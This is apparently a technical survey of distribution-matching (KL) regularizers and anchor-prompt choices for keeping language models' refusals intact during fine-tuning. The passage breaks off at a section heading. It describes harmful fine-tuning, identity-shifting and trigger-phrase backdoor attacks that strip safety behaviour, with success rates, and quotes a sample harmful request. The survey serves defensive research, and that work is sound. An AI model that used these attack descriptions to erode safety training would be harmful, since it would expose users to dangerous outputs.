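# Choosing anchor prompts for distribution-matching regularizers in safety-preserving fine-tuning

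## What is an anchor prompt, and what does the penalty do with it?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at one job, such as sorting news stories or writing code in an unusual language. Several companies sell this as a service, in which they train a copy of their model on a customer's examples and host the result. The starting model has normally had safety training and refuses requests such as how to break into a house. The fine-tuned model may no longer refuse, whether the examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers (harmful fine-tuning) or are all innocent (benign fine-tuning).

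In one family of methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning, the provider keeps a frozen copy of the safety-trained starting model, called the reference model, and adds to the training objective a penalty that grows as the fine-tuned model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. No training run can compare the two models on every possible input, so the provider chooses a finite set of inputs for each run. These inputs are the anchor prompts, and together they form the anchor set. Researchers also use "safety anchor", "alignment data", "reference data" or "replay data" for much the same thing.

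### Why refusals weaken

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) shows that safety training changes these probabilities mainly at the start of the answer. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, without safety training, answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully, but only 5.4% when its replies were made to start with "I cannot fulfill".

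Fine-tuning quickly removes behaviour that depends on a few opening tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 100 harmful examples. Its harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and to 87.9% after six. The model's token probabilities changed most at the opening tokens. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports the same pattern across five models, where harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

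Fine-tuning on harmless data can do nearly as much damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until it gave no harmful answers on HEx-PHI, then trained all its weights on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The harmful-response rate rose to 85.7% in a model that had been trained on 256 safety examples and 59.6% in one trained on about 10,000. When they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, the rates were 24.5% and 11.0%, but using 5,000 examples instead of 100 raised them to 58.8% and 31.2%. Screening the data helped only partly, since even the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety left rates above 52%.

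Researchers disagree about what has happened inside such a model. Guo and colleagues argue that the refusal signal survives but a stronger compliance signal overrides it near the output. When they copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, they recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusal tokens, and ten safety examples were enough to undo the damage from 100 examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) instead describes drift and distortion in the internal representations that produce refusals. On either account the output probabilities change, and an anchor penalty measures only that change, without directly constraining the model's internals.

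### The objective

In its general form the penalized objective is

L(θ) = T(θ) + λ · (1/n) · [D(x₁, θ) + … + D(xₙ, θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights in training, T for the task loss (the training loss on the customer's examples), and x₁ to xₙ for the anchor set. D measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities are from the reference model's on one anchor prompt. The penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss. At λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and at a very large λ the model's probabilities on the anchor prompts can hardly change.

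*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) raised the penalty weight from 0.5 to 100 while fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B on a sentiment task with harmful examples mixed in. The harmful-response rate fell from 4.4% to a low of 3.4%, and task accuracy fell from 93.92% to 92.78%. SafeGrad also removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient, so the penalty alone might behave differently. Weights from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the size of D depends on whether the code sums or averages over tokens and on how it fills its batches. SafeGrad uses 1 by default, and *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), which penalizes drift on safety-related tokens, uses 3.

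### Forward and reverse KL

For D, most of this work uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is not symmetric. Write p(v) for the probability that the reference model gives to token v, and q(v) for the fine-tuned model's. Then

forward KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln[p(v) / q(v)]

reverse KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) · ln[q(v) / p(v)]

with both sums running over the whole vocabulary. Forward KL averages over what the reference model would write, reverse KL over what the fine-tuned model would write.

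Suppose an anchor prompt asks for something harmful, and the vocabulary has only three tokens. Fine-tuning has made "Sure" thirty times as likely as it was:

| | Sorry | The | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, p | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model, q | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The forward KL is 0.89·ln(0.89/0.60) + 0.10·ln(1) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.30) = 0.35 + 0 − 0.03 = 0.32. The reverse KL is 0.60·ln(0.60/0.89) + 0.10·ln(1) + 0.30·ln(0.30/0.01) = −0.24 + 0 + 1.02 = 0.78. The reverse KL is more than twice as large because it weights the increase in "Sure" by its new probability, 0.30, while the forward KL weights it by the old one, 0.01.

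Forward KL becomes the larger of the two if fine-tuning removes an option. If q becomes 0.989, 0.001 and 0.01, so that "The" has almost vanished, forward KL is 0.37 and reverse KL is 0.10. On harmful requests, the worry is that fine-tuning adds compliance where there was almost none, and reverse KL penalizes that more in this toy case. SafeGrad nevertheless uses forward KL, as do most of the methods here that state a direction. One practical reason is that forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, which the provider can sample once before training. Reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's answers, so it needs fresh samples as that model changes.

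### Prompt, continuation and target

The phrase "KL on the anchor set" does not specify which prompts to use, what text to compare the two models on, or which distribution to match.

Anchor prompts can come from four sources. A provider can reuse the customer's task data, as *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) does, and as Qi and colleagues do with a constraint on the opening tokens. It can use harmful requests, as SafeGrad does. It can use ordinary harmless instructions, which Kaczér and colleagues also try, by mixing them into the training data. Or the model can write the prompts itself, an approach called generative replay, which *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) applies to safety.

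The continuation is the response text after the prompt. A model's next-token distribution depends on all the preceding text, so comparing two models at the tenth token of an answer requires the first nine. With a prompt and no continuation, the models can be compared only on their distributions over the first response token. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a prompt-only KL penalty for cases where no safe answers are available, and the formula in SafeGrad also conditions on the prompt alone. If such a formula refers to next-token probabilities, it constrains only the first response token. If it refers to whole answers, computing it requires sampling them.

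The first token matters a good deal, but it does not determine the rest of the answer. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the base model still answered 16.4% of requests harmfully when forced to begin with "I cannot". When they forced safety-trained models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the harmful-response rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

If you sum the next-token KL along each answer sampled from the reference model and average over those answers, you get the forward KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers. Swapping the models' roles and using answers sampled from the fine-tuned model gives the reverse KL. Continuations from other sources give neither, but they may still be useful. For example, applying the penalty along the text of a harmful answer preserves whatever tendency the reference model has to recover after starting such an answer.

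The target is the distribution that the fine-tuned model has to match. It is normally the reference model's, but *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* matches a calibrated version of that distribution, and *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) trains a separate safety teacher and uses its probabilities as soft refusal labels. A better target can make the fine-tuned model safer than the starting model, but the penalty then teaches new behaviour as well as preserving old behaviour.

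### Training on the reference model's own answers

A provider can match distributions without computing a KL term at all. Suppose it samples an answer y from the reference model and adds the pair (x, y) to the training data with the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln q(y|x). Averaged over the reference model's answers, and with ln p added and subtracted, that loss becomes

E[−ln q(y|x)] = E[−ln p(y|x)] + E[ln p(y|x) − ln q(y|x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

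The entropy H(p) depends only on the frozen reference model, so it is constant and contributes nothing to the gradient. In the three-token example, the cross-entropy of 0.70 is the sum of an entropy of 0.38 and a forward KL of 0.32. Mixing in on-policy responses, which are answers the reference model generated, is therefore equivalent to distribution matching. Fang and colleagues note that if these examples make up a share r of the training mixture, the penalty weight λ is r/(1 − r), so a tenth of the data corresponds to a λ of about 0.11.

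Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Forgetting in Language Models* and point to one difference in practice. Cross-entropy uses each sampled token as the single right answer, while KL uses the reference model's whole distribution, so the gradients are the same on average but the cross-entropy gradient is noisier. The identity also assumes that the text is sampled from the reference model's distribution. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) instead generates its refusals from the original model greedily, always taking the most likely token. Cross-entropy on this text trains the model towards a single refusal rather than the full distribution.

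The identity fails when the answers come from another model or a human writer, because the expectation is no longer over p. Marek and colleagues tested this while teaching Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a hardware description language, using pretraining data from a different model family as replay text. KL on that text almost eliminated forgetting, measured on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks, but cross-entropy on the same text caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest that cross-entropy forces the model to learn the foreign text, while KL only penalizes changes in its predictions.

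That experiment did not concern safety, but a comparison in SafeGrad does. With ten harmful prompts as anchors, the harmful-response rate was 4.6% with KL to the reference model and 31.5% with cross-entropy on the dataset's safe answers. Outside answers can still help when there are more of them. Yi and colleagues found that cross-entropy needed at least 100 examples to come close.

Both parts of the idea come from continual learning, which predates safety fine-tuning and studies how to train a network on new tasks without losing old ones. Learning without Forgetting, by Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem, trained a network on new data while preserving its old outputs. Replay methods mixed stored examples of earlier tasks into training, and generative replay then replaced those examples with samples from a model.

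### Why the penalty does nothing at first

Fine-tuning starts from the reference model, so at the first step q equals p on every anchor. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when the distributions agree, so the penalty starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. This holds for both forward and reverse KL, any anchor set and any λ. For forward KL, the gradient with respect to a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is q(v) − p(v), which is zero at the start. In the table above, it is −0.29 for "Sorry" and +0.29 for "Sure", so a descent step pushes both back towards the reference.

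Cross-entropy on answers sampled from the original model also has zero gradient at the start of fine-tuning, but only on average. The model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.89, so a sampled "Sorry" gives that token's logit a gradient of −0.11, and any other sample gives it +0.89. These cancel when weighted by their probabilities, 0.89 and 0.11. With answers from another source, the gradients generally don't cancel, so the penalty starts changing the model before it has drifted.

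The penalty has no gradient until the model has moved, so the task loss alone decides the first update. After that the penalty pulls the model back, but weakly at first, because for small movements it grows with the square of the distance. This should matter little with small steps, but it may matter with large ones, since two steps took the model of Qi and colleagues from 1.5% to 22.4%. Chen and colleagues switch on their prompt-only penalty after a short warm-up on the task or after the first real update, because they need its gradient to choose among anchors.

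### How researchers count harmful answers

Papers call the harmful-response rate the attack success rate or the harmful score. An automatic judge, usually another language model, classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. The judges and test requests vary between papers.

| Work | Harmful test requests | Judge | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | HEx-PHI | GPT-4 | Share judged harmful |
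| Guo and colleagues | HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | Share judged unsafe |
| Yi and colleagues | 1,000 BeaverTails prompts | Llama-Guard-3-8B | Share flagged unsafe |
| Fang and colleagues | Four safety datasets | A guard model | Share flagged unsafe |
| Chen and colleagues | HH and HEx-PHI | Pairwise automatic judge | Share of comparisons won against ordinary fine-tuning |

Models that score 4% in different rows may not be equally safe. Chen and colleagues report win rates, a different measure on which ordinary fine-tuning scores 50% by construction, however harmful it is. Their method won 87.98% of comparisons on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while its attack success rate was 15.8%, compared with 52.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. They report that their conclusions held when they changed judges, which supports rankings within one paper more than comparisons between papers.

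A model can also get a low harmful-response rate by refusing everything. Chen and colleagues therefore measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and found a rate of 5.8%, 1.1 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Many of the harmful-response rates in this literature are reported without an over-refusal rate.

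## Can the user's own training data serve as anchors?

A fine-tuning provider can use the customer's own training examples as anchors, which requires no extra data. The penalty then compares the fine-tuned model with the reference model on the same answers used for training, so each answer token contributes to both the task loss and the penalty.

### How far one token can move

As before, p(v) is the reference model's probability for token v and q(v) the fine-tuned model's. Write d(v) for the share of the training data in which v comes next after a given piece of text. With forward KL, the two terms at one position are

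−Σ d(v) · ln q(v) + λ · Σ p(v) · ln[p(v) / q(v)]

The part Σ p(v) · ln p(v) doesn't depend on q, so we can drop it. That leaves −Σ [d(v) + λp(v)] · ln q(v), which is 1 + λ times the cross-entropy between q and a mixture of d and p. Cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is

q*(v) = [d(v) + λp(v)] / (1 + λ)

The optimum is a weighted average of the training data's next-token distribution, d, and the reference model's. If a prompt occurs only once in the data, d is 1 for the next token of that example and 0 for every other token. If the reference model gives that token zero probability, the token's optimal probability is 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 at λ = 0.1, 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.1 at λ = 9.

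If the reference model gives almost no probability to each token of a ten-token answer, the fine-tuned model would produce the whole answer with probability 0.39 at λ = 0.1 and about 0.001 at λ = 1, because the token probabilities multiply. Few real answers are like this, because once a harmful answer has begun, the reference model often gives the rest of it high probability. If only the first three tokens have almost no probability under the reference model and the other seven have 0.8 each, the fine-tuned model would produce the whole answer with probability 0.66 at λ = 0.1 and 0.06 at λ = 1.

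These figures apply when the model samples its tokens. With greedy decoding, it would reproduce the full answer at any λ below 1, since the trained token has more than half the probability at every position.

Reverse KL gives no such simple formula, but one can solve for the optimum numerically:

| Reference model's probability for the trained token | λ | Optimum with forward KL | Optimum with reverse KL |
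|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Forward KL suppresses an unlikely token and a nearly impossible one almost equally. Reverse KL suppresses the nearly impossible token much more strongly, but at a small λ it suppresses the unlikely token less than forward KL does.

The objective pushes the model toward the optimum, but a real run may end elsewhere. The derivation assumes that the model can fit every position separately and that training continues until the loss stops falling. Real models share weights across positions and usually train for a few epochs. The formula also applies equally to harmful tokens and tokens the customer wants, so a large λ can stop the model from learning a task that contradicts the reference model, such as arithmetic with swapped operators.

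### Harmful data bring their own anchors

If an attacker mixes harmful requests and compliant answers into the training data, those requests become anchors too, so the penalty acts on prompts that the reference model would refuse. A harmless dataset, say of news stories and their topics, contains no such prompts, so the penalty can protect refusals only indirectly. This works if matching the reference model on harmless prompts also prevents the weight changes that would weaken refusals.

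*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* tracked the penalty on individual examples while fine-tuning on a mixture of task data and harmful data. On the task data, the penalty stayed small and steady, and the task loss nearly matched that of a run without the penalty. On the harmful examples, the penalty was much larger and the task loss stayed higher than in the unpenalized run, so the model learned the harmful answers more slowly. The training code had no labels marking which examples were harmful. This penalty covers only a small set of tokens, but the same reasoning applies to KL over the whole vocabulary.

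Even on harmful examples, the penalty works mainly at the start of the answer. The reference model predicts each later token given the harmful opening from the training text, and safety-trained models often continue such openings harmfully, as Qi and colleagues found. After the opening, the penalty therefore matches the fine-tuned model to a reference model that would often comply as well.

### Limiting the opening tokens

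Qi and colleagues built their method around these opening tokens. They apply no separate KL term. Instead they replace the task loss on each answer token with

(2/β) · ln(1 + [p/q]^β)

where p and q are now the two models' probabilities for the token in the training answer, and β is a constant that depends on the position. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary task gradient multiplied by

m = 2 / (1 + [q/p]^β)

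At the start of fine-tuning q equals p, so m is 1 and the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. As the token becomes more likely than it was in the reference model, m shrinks. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones, which gives these multipliers:

| Rise in the token's probability | First token (β = 0.5) | Tokens 2–5 (β = 2) | Later tokens (β = 0.1) |
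|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

If the reference model already gives a token a probability of 0.8, fine-tuning can raise that probability by at most a quarter, so the token's multiplier never falls below 0.78, even at β = 2. The model can therefore learn an answer almost normally if its opening is likely under the reference model, but it learns very slowly to produce an opening that the reference model would almost never write.

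Qi and colleagues trace the vulnerability of the opening tokens after safety training to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what would follow one. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradients were much larger at the first few token positions than at later ones.

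They also tried to remove the weakness before fine-tuning by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When the first five to forty tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the model's harmful-response rate fell from 42.1–57.0% to 2.8–4.5%. The model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though it lost somewhat less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data.

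They tested the constrained loss against three attacks. In the first, they trained on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. In the second, called identity shifting, they trained the model to describe itself as an absolutely obedient agent and to begin its answers by agreeing. In the third, a backdoor attack, they trained on 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase and had harmful answers. The table gives harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI, counting an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst score on a five-point scale.

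| Attack | Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Harmful examples | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Identity shifting | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 0% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
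| Backdoor, with trigger | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

Without the trigger, both backdoored models stayed below 2% under the constraint. The constraint used only the customer's dataset, with no added safety examples.

Unlike a KL penalty, the method never pulls the model back. The multiplier m is always positive, so the loss only slows the model's movement towards the training token. If the data always have the same token in a given position, the loss keeps falling until that token's probability reaches 1. The protection should then depend on the number and size of the provider's training steps.

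*Learning to Stay Safe* has evidence that fits this. In its tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on harmful data at learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, constrained fine-tuning lost much of its protection at the higher learning rates, while the paper's KL-based method kept harmfulness low throughout. In the main experiment, which used a separately chosen learning rate, 300 harmful examples and 20 epochs, constrained fine-tuning still held five models to harmfulness rates between 4.3% and 14.0%, against about 97% for ordinary fine-tuning.

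Constrained fine-tuning did worse in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* than in Qi and colleagues' experiments. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, constrained fine-tuning left harmful-response rates of 45.5% to 80.0%, depending on the task. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, was 55.95%, slightly below the model's 56.56% before training. The run processed 15,000 examples, counting repeats, in batches of two, so longer training may partly explain the worse results. The test requests and the judge also differed from those of Qi and colleagues.

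### Varying the penalty weight by example

A single λ has to be large enough for harmful examples and small enough for useful ones. *Learning to Stay Safe* avoids this compromise with adaptive regularization, which changes the weight during training. A separate safety critic gives each batch a risk score s between 0 and 1. The KL penalty then gets the weight w = 0.1 + 0.8s, and the task loss gets 1 − w.

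In the earlier formula, λ is w/(1 − w), which runs from 0.11 for a batch with no apparent risk to 9 for one with the highest risk score. Because the two weights add up to 1, the forward-KL optimum is (1 − w) · d + w · p. At that optimum, a token that the reference model would never write can have a probability of up to 0.9 in the lowest-risk batches but only 0.1 in the highest-risk ones.

The researchers built two kinds of critic:

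- The activation critic is a linear classifier that reads the reference model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
- The judge critic is another language model, gpt-oss-20b, which scores the answers of the reference model and the model in training from 1 to 5.

After harmful fine-tuning, the two critics gave harmful-response rates within half a percentage point of each other on all five models.

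The anchors are still the customer's training examples, and the researchers compute the penalty on the training answers. They write the penalty as reverse KL in the main text but describe using forward KL in the implementation. They use outside data only to train the activation critic, combining harmful requests, mostly from public red-teaming sets, with harmless instructions. A provider that uses this critic therefore needs a set of harmful prompts, even though none of them serves as an anchor.

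Before fixing the range of weights, the researchers tested constant weights on 300 harmful examples. With 0.9 on the task loss and 0.1 on the penalty, the harmful-response rate exceeded 89%. With the weights reversed, it was 9.3% on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% on Llama-3.2-3B. The per-token optimum predicts the same order, since a token with zero probability under the reference model can reach a probability of 0.9 in the first setting and 0.1 in the second. In the main experiment, the adaptive method scored 9.1% and 6.7% on the same models, almost the same as the constant heavy penalty. The critic therefore adds little when all the data are harmful. It should help more on mixed data, where it can relax the penalty on the useful examples.

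In that main experiment, the researchers took both the training examples and the test requests from HEx-PHI, with 300 instructions each time, so the test requests appear to be the anchors themselves. Their tests on other benchmarks are more informative. The table shows harmful-response rates after harmful fine-tuning, averaged over five models. These rates use a broader measure of harm than the HEx-PHI figures above.

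| Test requests | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning | Adaptive regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 82.6% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| HarmBench | 85.3% | 10.9% | 9.5% |
| SORRY-Bench | 74.5% | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| BeaverTails | 40.9% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| PROBE-Bench | 31.4% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Adaptive regularization gave the lower rate in 23 of the 25 model-benchmark pairs, but the average gap to constrained fine-tuning was only 2.4 points (6.5% against 8.9%). PROBE-Bench is the researchers' own dataset and also supplied the activation critic's training examples, so its row is not an independent test. The choice of measure also matters a good deal, as Phi-3.5-mini scored 1.7% on HEx-PHI in the main experiment and 13.3% in this one.

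The adaptive method had a larger advantage against the backdoor attack. On Qwen2.5-7B with the trigger present, the harmful-response rate was 93.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.0% after constrained fine-tuning and 13.0% with the adaptive method. The advantage was smaller against identity shifting, where the same model's rate was 22.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and still 16.0% with the adaptive method. This is probably because the identity-shifting examples teach obedience in general and include little that a critic would score as harmful, so the penalty stays weak.

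The researchers also mixed harmful examples into Alpaca at shares of 1% to 9%. Ordinary fine-tuning gave rates of 63% to 95% across the five models, and adaptive regularization gave 1% to 9%. The adaptively trained models' win rates on Alpaca instructions were at most 6 points below those of ordinary fine-tuning, and in a few cases higher.

### Penalizing only the tokens that carry refusals

Applying the penalty to fewer tokens also leaves room for the task. PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, applies it to only 50 tokens of the vocabulary. To choose them, the researchers collected safe answers to harmful questions from a safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each position in those answers, they compared its next-token probabilities with those of its base model. They kept the 50 tokens whose probability the safety-trained model raised most on average.

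The top ten tokens include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also a comma, "or" and "but". These tokens do affect refusals. Raising the scores of all 50 in the base model reduced its harmful-response rate on JailbreakBench from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Blocking the 50 tokens increased the rate to 41.5%.

During fine-tuning, PACT applies forward KL to these tokens at every answer position of the customer's examples. It uses harmful questions only to pick the tokens, not as anchors. PACT weights each token by multiplying its reference-model probability by the size of its earlier rise, then rescales the results to sum to 1. It weights only the reference side, so the target differs from the model's own distribution before training begins, and the penalty has a gradient from the first step.

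PACT also changes the target to deal with harmful openings. It computes a second reference distribution from the preceding answer tokens, without the user's prompt, and mixes it with the usual one. The second distribution's share depends on how widely probability spreads over the 50 tokens, measured from 0 to 1. The method passes the difference between two of these spreads through a sigmoid, so the share can only lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Even a harmless example therefore gets at least a quarter of its target from the distribution computed without the prompt, until the share begins to decay later in the answer.

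With 10% harmful data in the training set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave these results (SST-2 is a sentiment task and AG News sorts news stories by topic):

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PACT | HarmBench, ordinary | HarmBench, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.65% | 80.89% | 94.5% | 29.5% |
| SST-2 | 95.87% | 92.78% | 95.0% | 20.5% |
| AG News | 89.90% | 89.10% | 95.0% | 13.5% |

A rate of 29.5% is still about four times the model's 7.0% before fine-tuning. Protection was better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the HarmBench rate after training on GSM8K was 0%, compared with 87.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

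The researchers then rebuilt the method one component at a time on AG News. Their starting point was a plain KL penalty over the whole vocabulary on the training examples, the simplest use of the customer's data as anchors:

| Version | Accuracy | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| KL over the 50 tokens | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
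| Unequal weights for the tokens | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| Prompt-free distribution mixed into the target | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Smaller share of that distribution later in the answer | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Plain KL lowered the HarmBench rate only from 95.0% to 73.0%. Restricting it to the 50 tokens lowered the rate by another 4 points, while changing the target lowered it by 41, so the name "safety tokens" describes the less important part of the method. Matching the reference model on a harmful training example gives weak protection if that model has just read a harmful request and a compliant opening. This fits Qi and colleagues' measurements of supplied openings.

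Plain KL did much better in the constant-weight test of *Learning to Stay Safe*, where the penalty had nine times the weight of the task loss. The two tests use different weights and data, and the code may also scale the KL term differently, so a provider can't tell from them which penalty weight it would need.

### When the training data are harmless

If the anchors include no harmful requests, the penalty has only its indirect effect. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on three harmless tasks: SAMSum (summarizing conversations), SQL Create Context (writing database queries) and GSM8K. The task score is accuracy for GSM8K and ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, for the other two.

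| Model | Task | Harmful-response rate, ordinary | Harmful-response rate, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SQL | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | SAMSum | 2.0% | 2.4% | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | SQL | 2.8% | 2.4% | 99.2 | 98.6 |
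| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | GSM8K | 2.9% | 1.7% | 63.3 | 63.6 |

The indirect effect was large for Llama-2 on SAMSum and SQL. One plausible explanation is that a model trained on summaries or queries learns to answer without a preamble and does the same for harmful requests. Limiting the change in opening tokens would also limit this habit. The Gemma results are weak evidence about protection because ordinary fine-tuning barely harmed the model's safety. On GSM8K, Llama-2 started at 25.5% accuracy and gained 16.2 points from ordinary fine-tuning and 11.9 from the constrained version. The constraint reduced the accuracy gain by about a quarter and the harmful-response rate by 1.3 points.

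The effect is less reliable in other models. *Learning to Stay Safe* fine-tuned five models on GSM8K and tested them on HEx-PHI. In its main experiment, the same models had rates of 0.3% to 8.7% before harmful fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning | Adaptive regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 29.0% | 22.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
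| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 14.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |

Both methods worked well on the Llama models and poorly on the others, and constrained fine-tuning left Qwen2.5-3B less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did. The adaptive method has an inherent disadvantage here because a good critic scores arithmetic problems as harmless, which drives the penalty weight towards its minimum of 0.1 when all the protection must be indirect.

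*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* also includes a run on AG News with no harmful data, but ordinary fine-tuning did almost no damage to safety there. The HarmBench rate started at 7.0% and was 8.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.0% with PACT, which lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The run therefore can't show whether PACT protects against harmless data that do weaken refusals.

The broadest test of a plain KL penalty on harmless data comes from Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on either MATH (competition problems) or TACO (programming tasks). They applied reverse KL over the full vocabulary at each position of the training examples, which were the only anchors. They tested refusal, jailbreak resistance, truthfulness, flattery of the user, bias, attitudes to being shut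 down and instruction following.

They compared 112 combinations of model, task and measure with the model before fine-tuning. They called a result "equivalent" if a statistical test placed the change within 5 percentage points, "shifted" if it placed the change outside that range, and "indeterminate" otherwise.

| λ | Average size of change | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
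| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 | 53 |

At λ = 0.5 the penalty halved the average change, and at 0.05 it made little difference. Internal activations showed a similar but smaller recovery. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on MATH, the distance between the average activations for the two sides of a refusal contrast was 0.87 of its original size at λ = 0.05 and 0.92 at higher values. Nearly half of the 112 results were indeterminate at every setting, and Elcock and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed. The averages also combine refusal with many other behaviours, so they don't isolate the effect on harmful requests.

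The KL penalty reduced good changes along with bad ones because it pulls both back towards the starting model. Without a penalty, fine-tuning four models improved 28 of 60 combinations of model and measure and worsened 30. A provider that wants to keep an accidental improvement in, say, truthfulness would need to treat that behaviour separately.

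## What do harmful requests protect when they are the anchors?

If a customer's data contain no request that the reference model would refuse, a penalty computed on those data protects refusals only as a side effect. A provider can protect them directly by adding harmful requests as anchors, such as "How to make a homemade bomb?". The penalty then rises as soon as the model's refusals weaken, whatever the customer's examples are about.

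Separate anchors should also interfere less with the task. When the customer's examples serve as anchors, the task loss and the penalty compete at every answer token. With harmful requests as anchors, the two terms apply to different prompts, so at any λ a flexible enough model could learn the training answers on the customer's prompts and keep the reference model's probabilities on the anchors. In practice the terms still compete, because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt. They compete much more if the customer's data also contain harmful requests, but in that case the provider wants the penalty to outweigh the task loss.

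Yi and colleagues measured this competition as the cosine similarity between the task gradient and the gradient of a safety loss on harmful requests. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The similarity was 0.02 on harmless task data, so learning the task had almost no immediate effect on safety. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, −0.09 at half, −0.13 at three quarters and −0.16 when all of it was harmful.

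### Removing the part of the task update that weakens refusals

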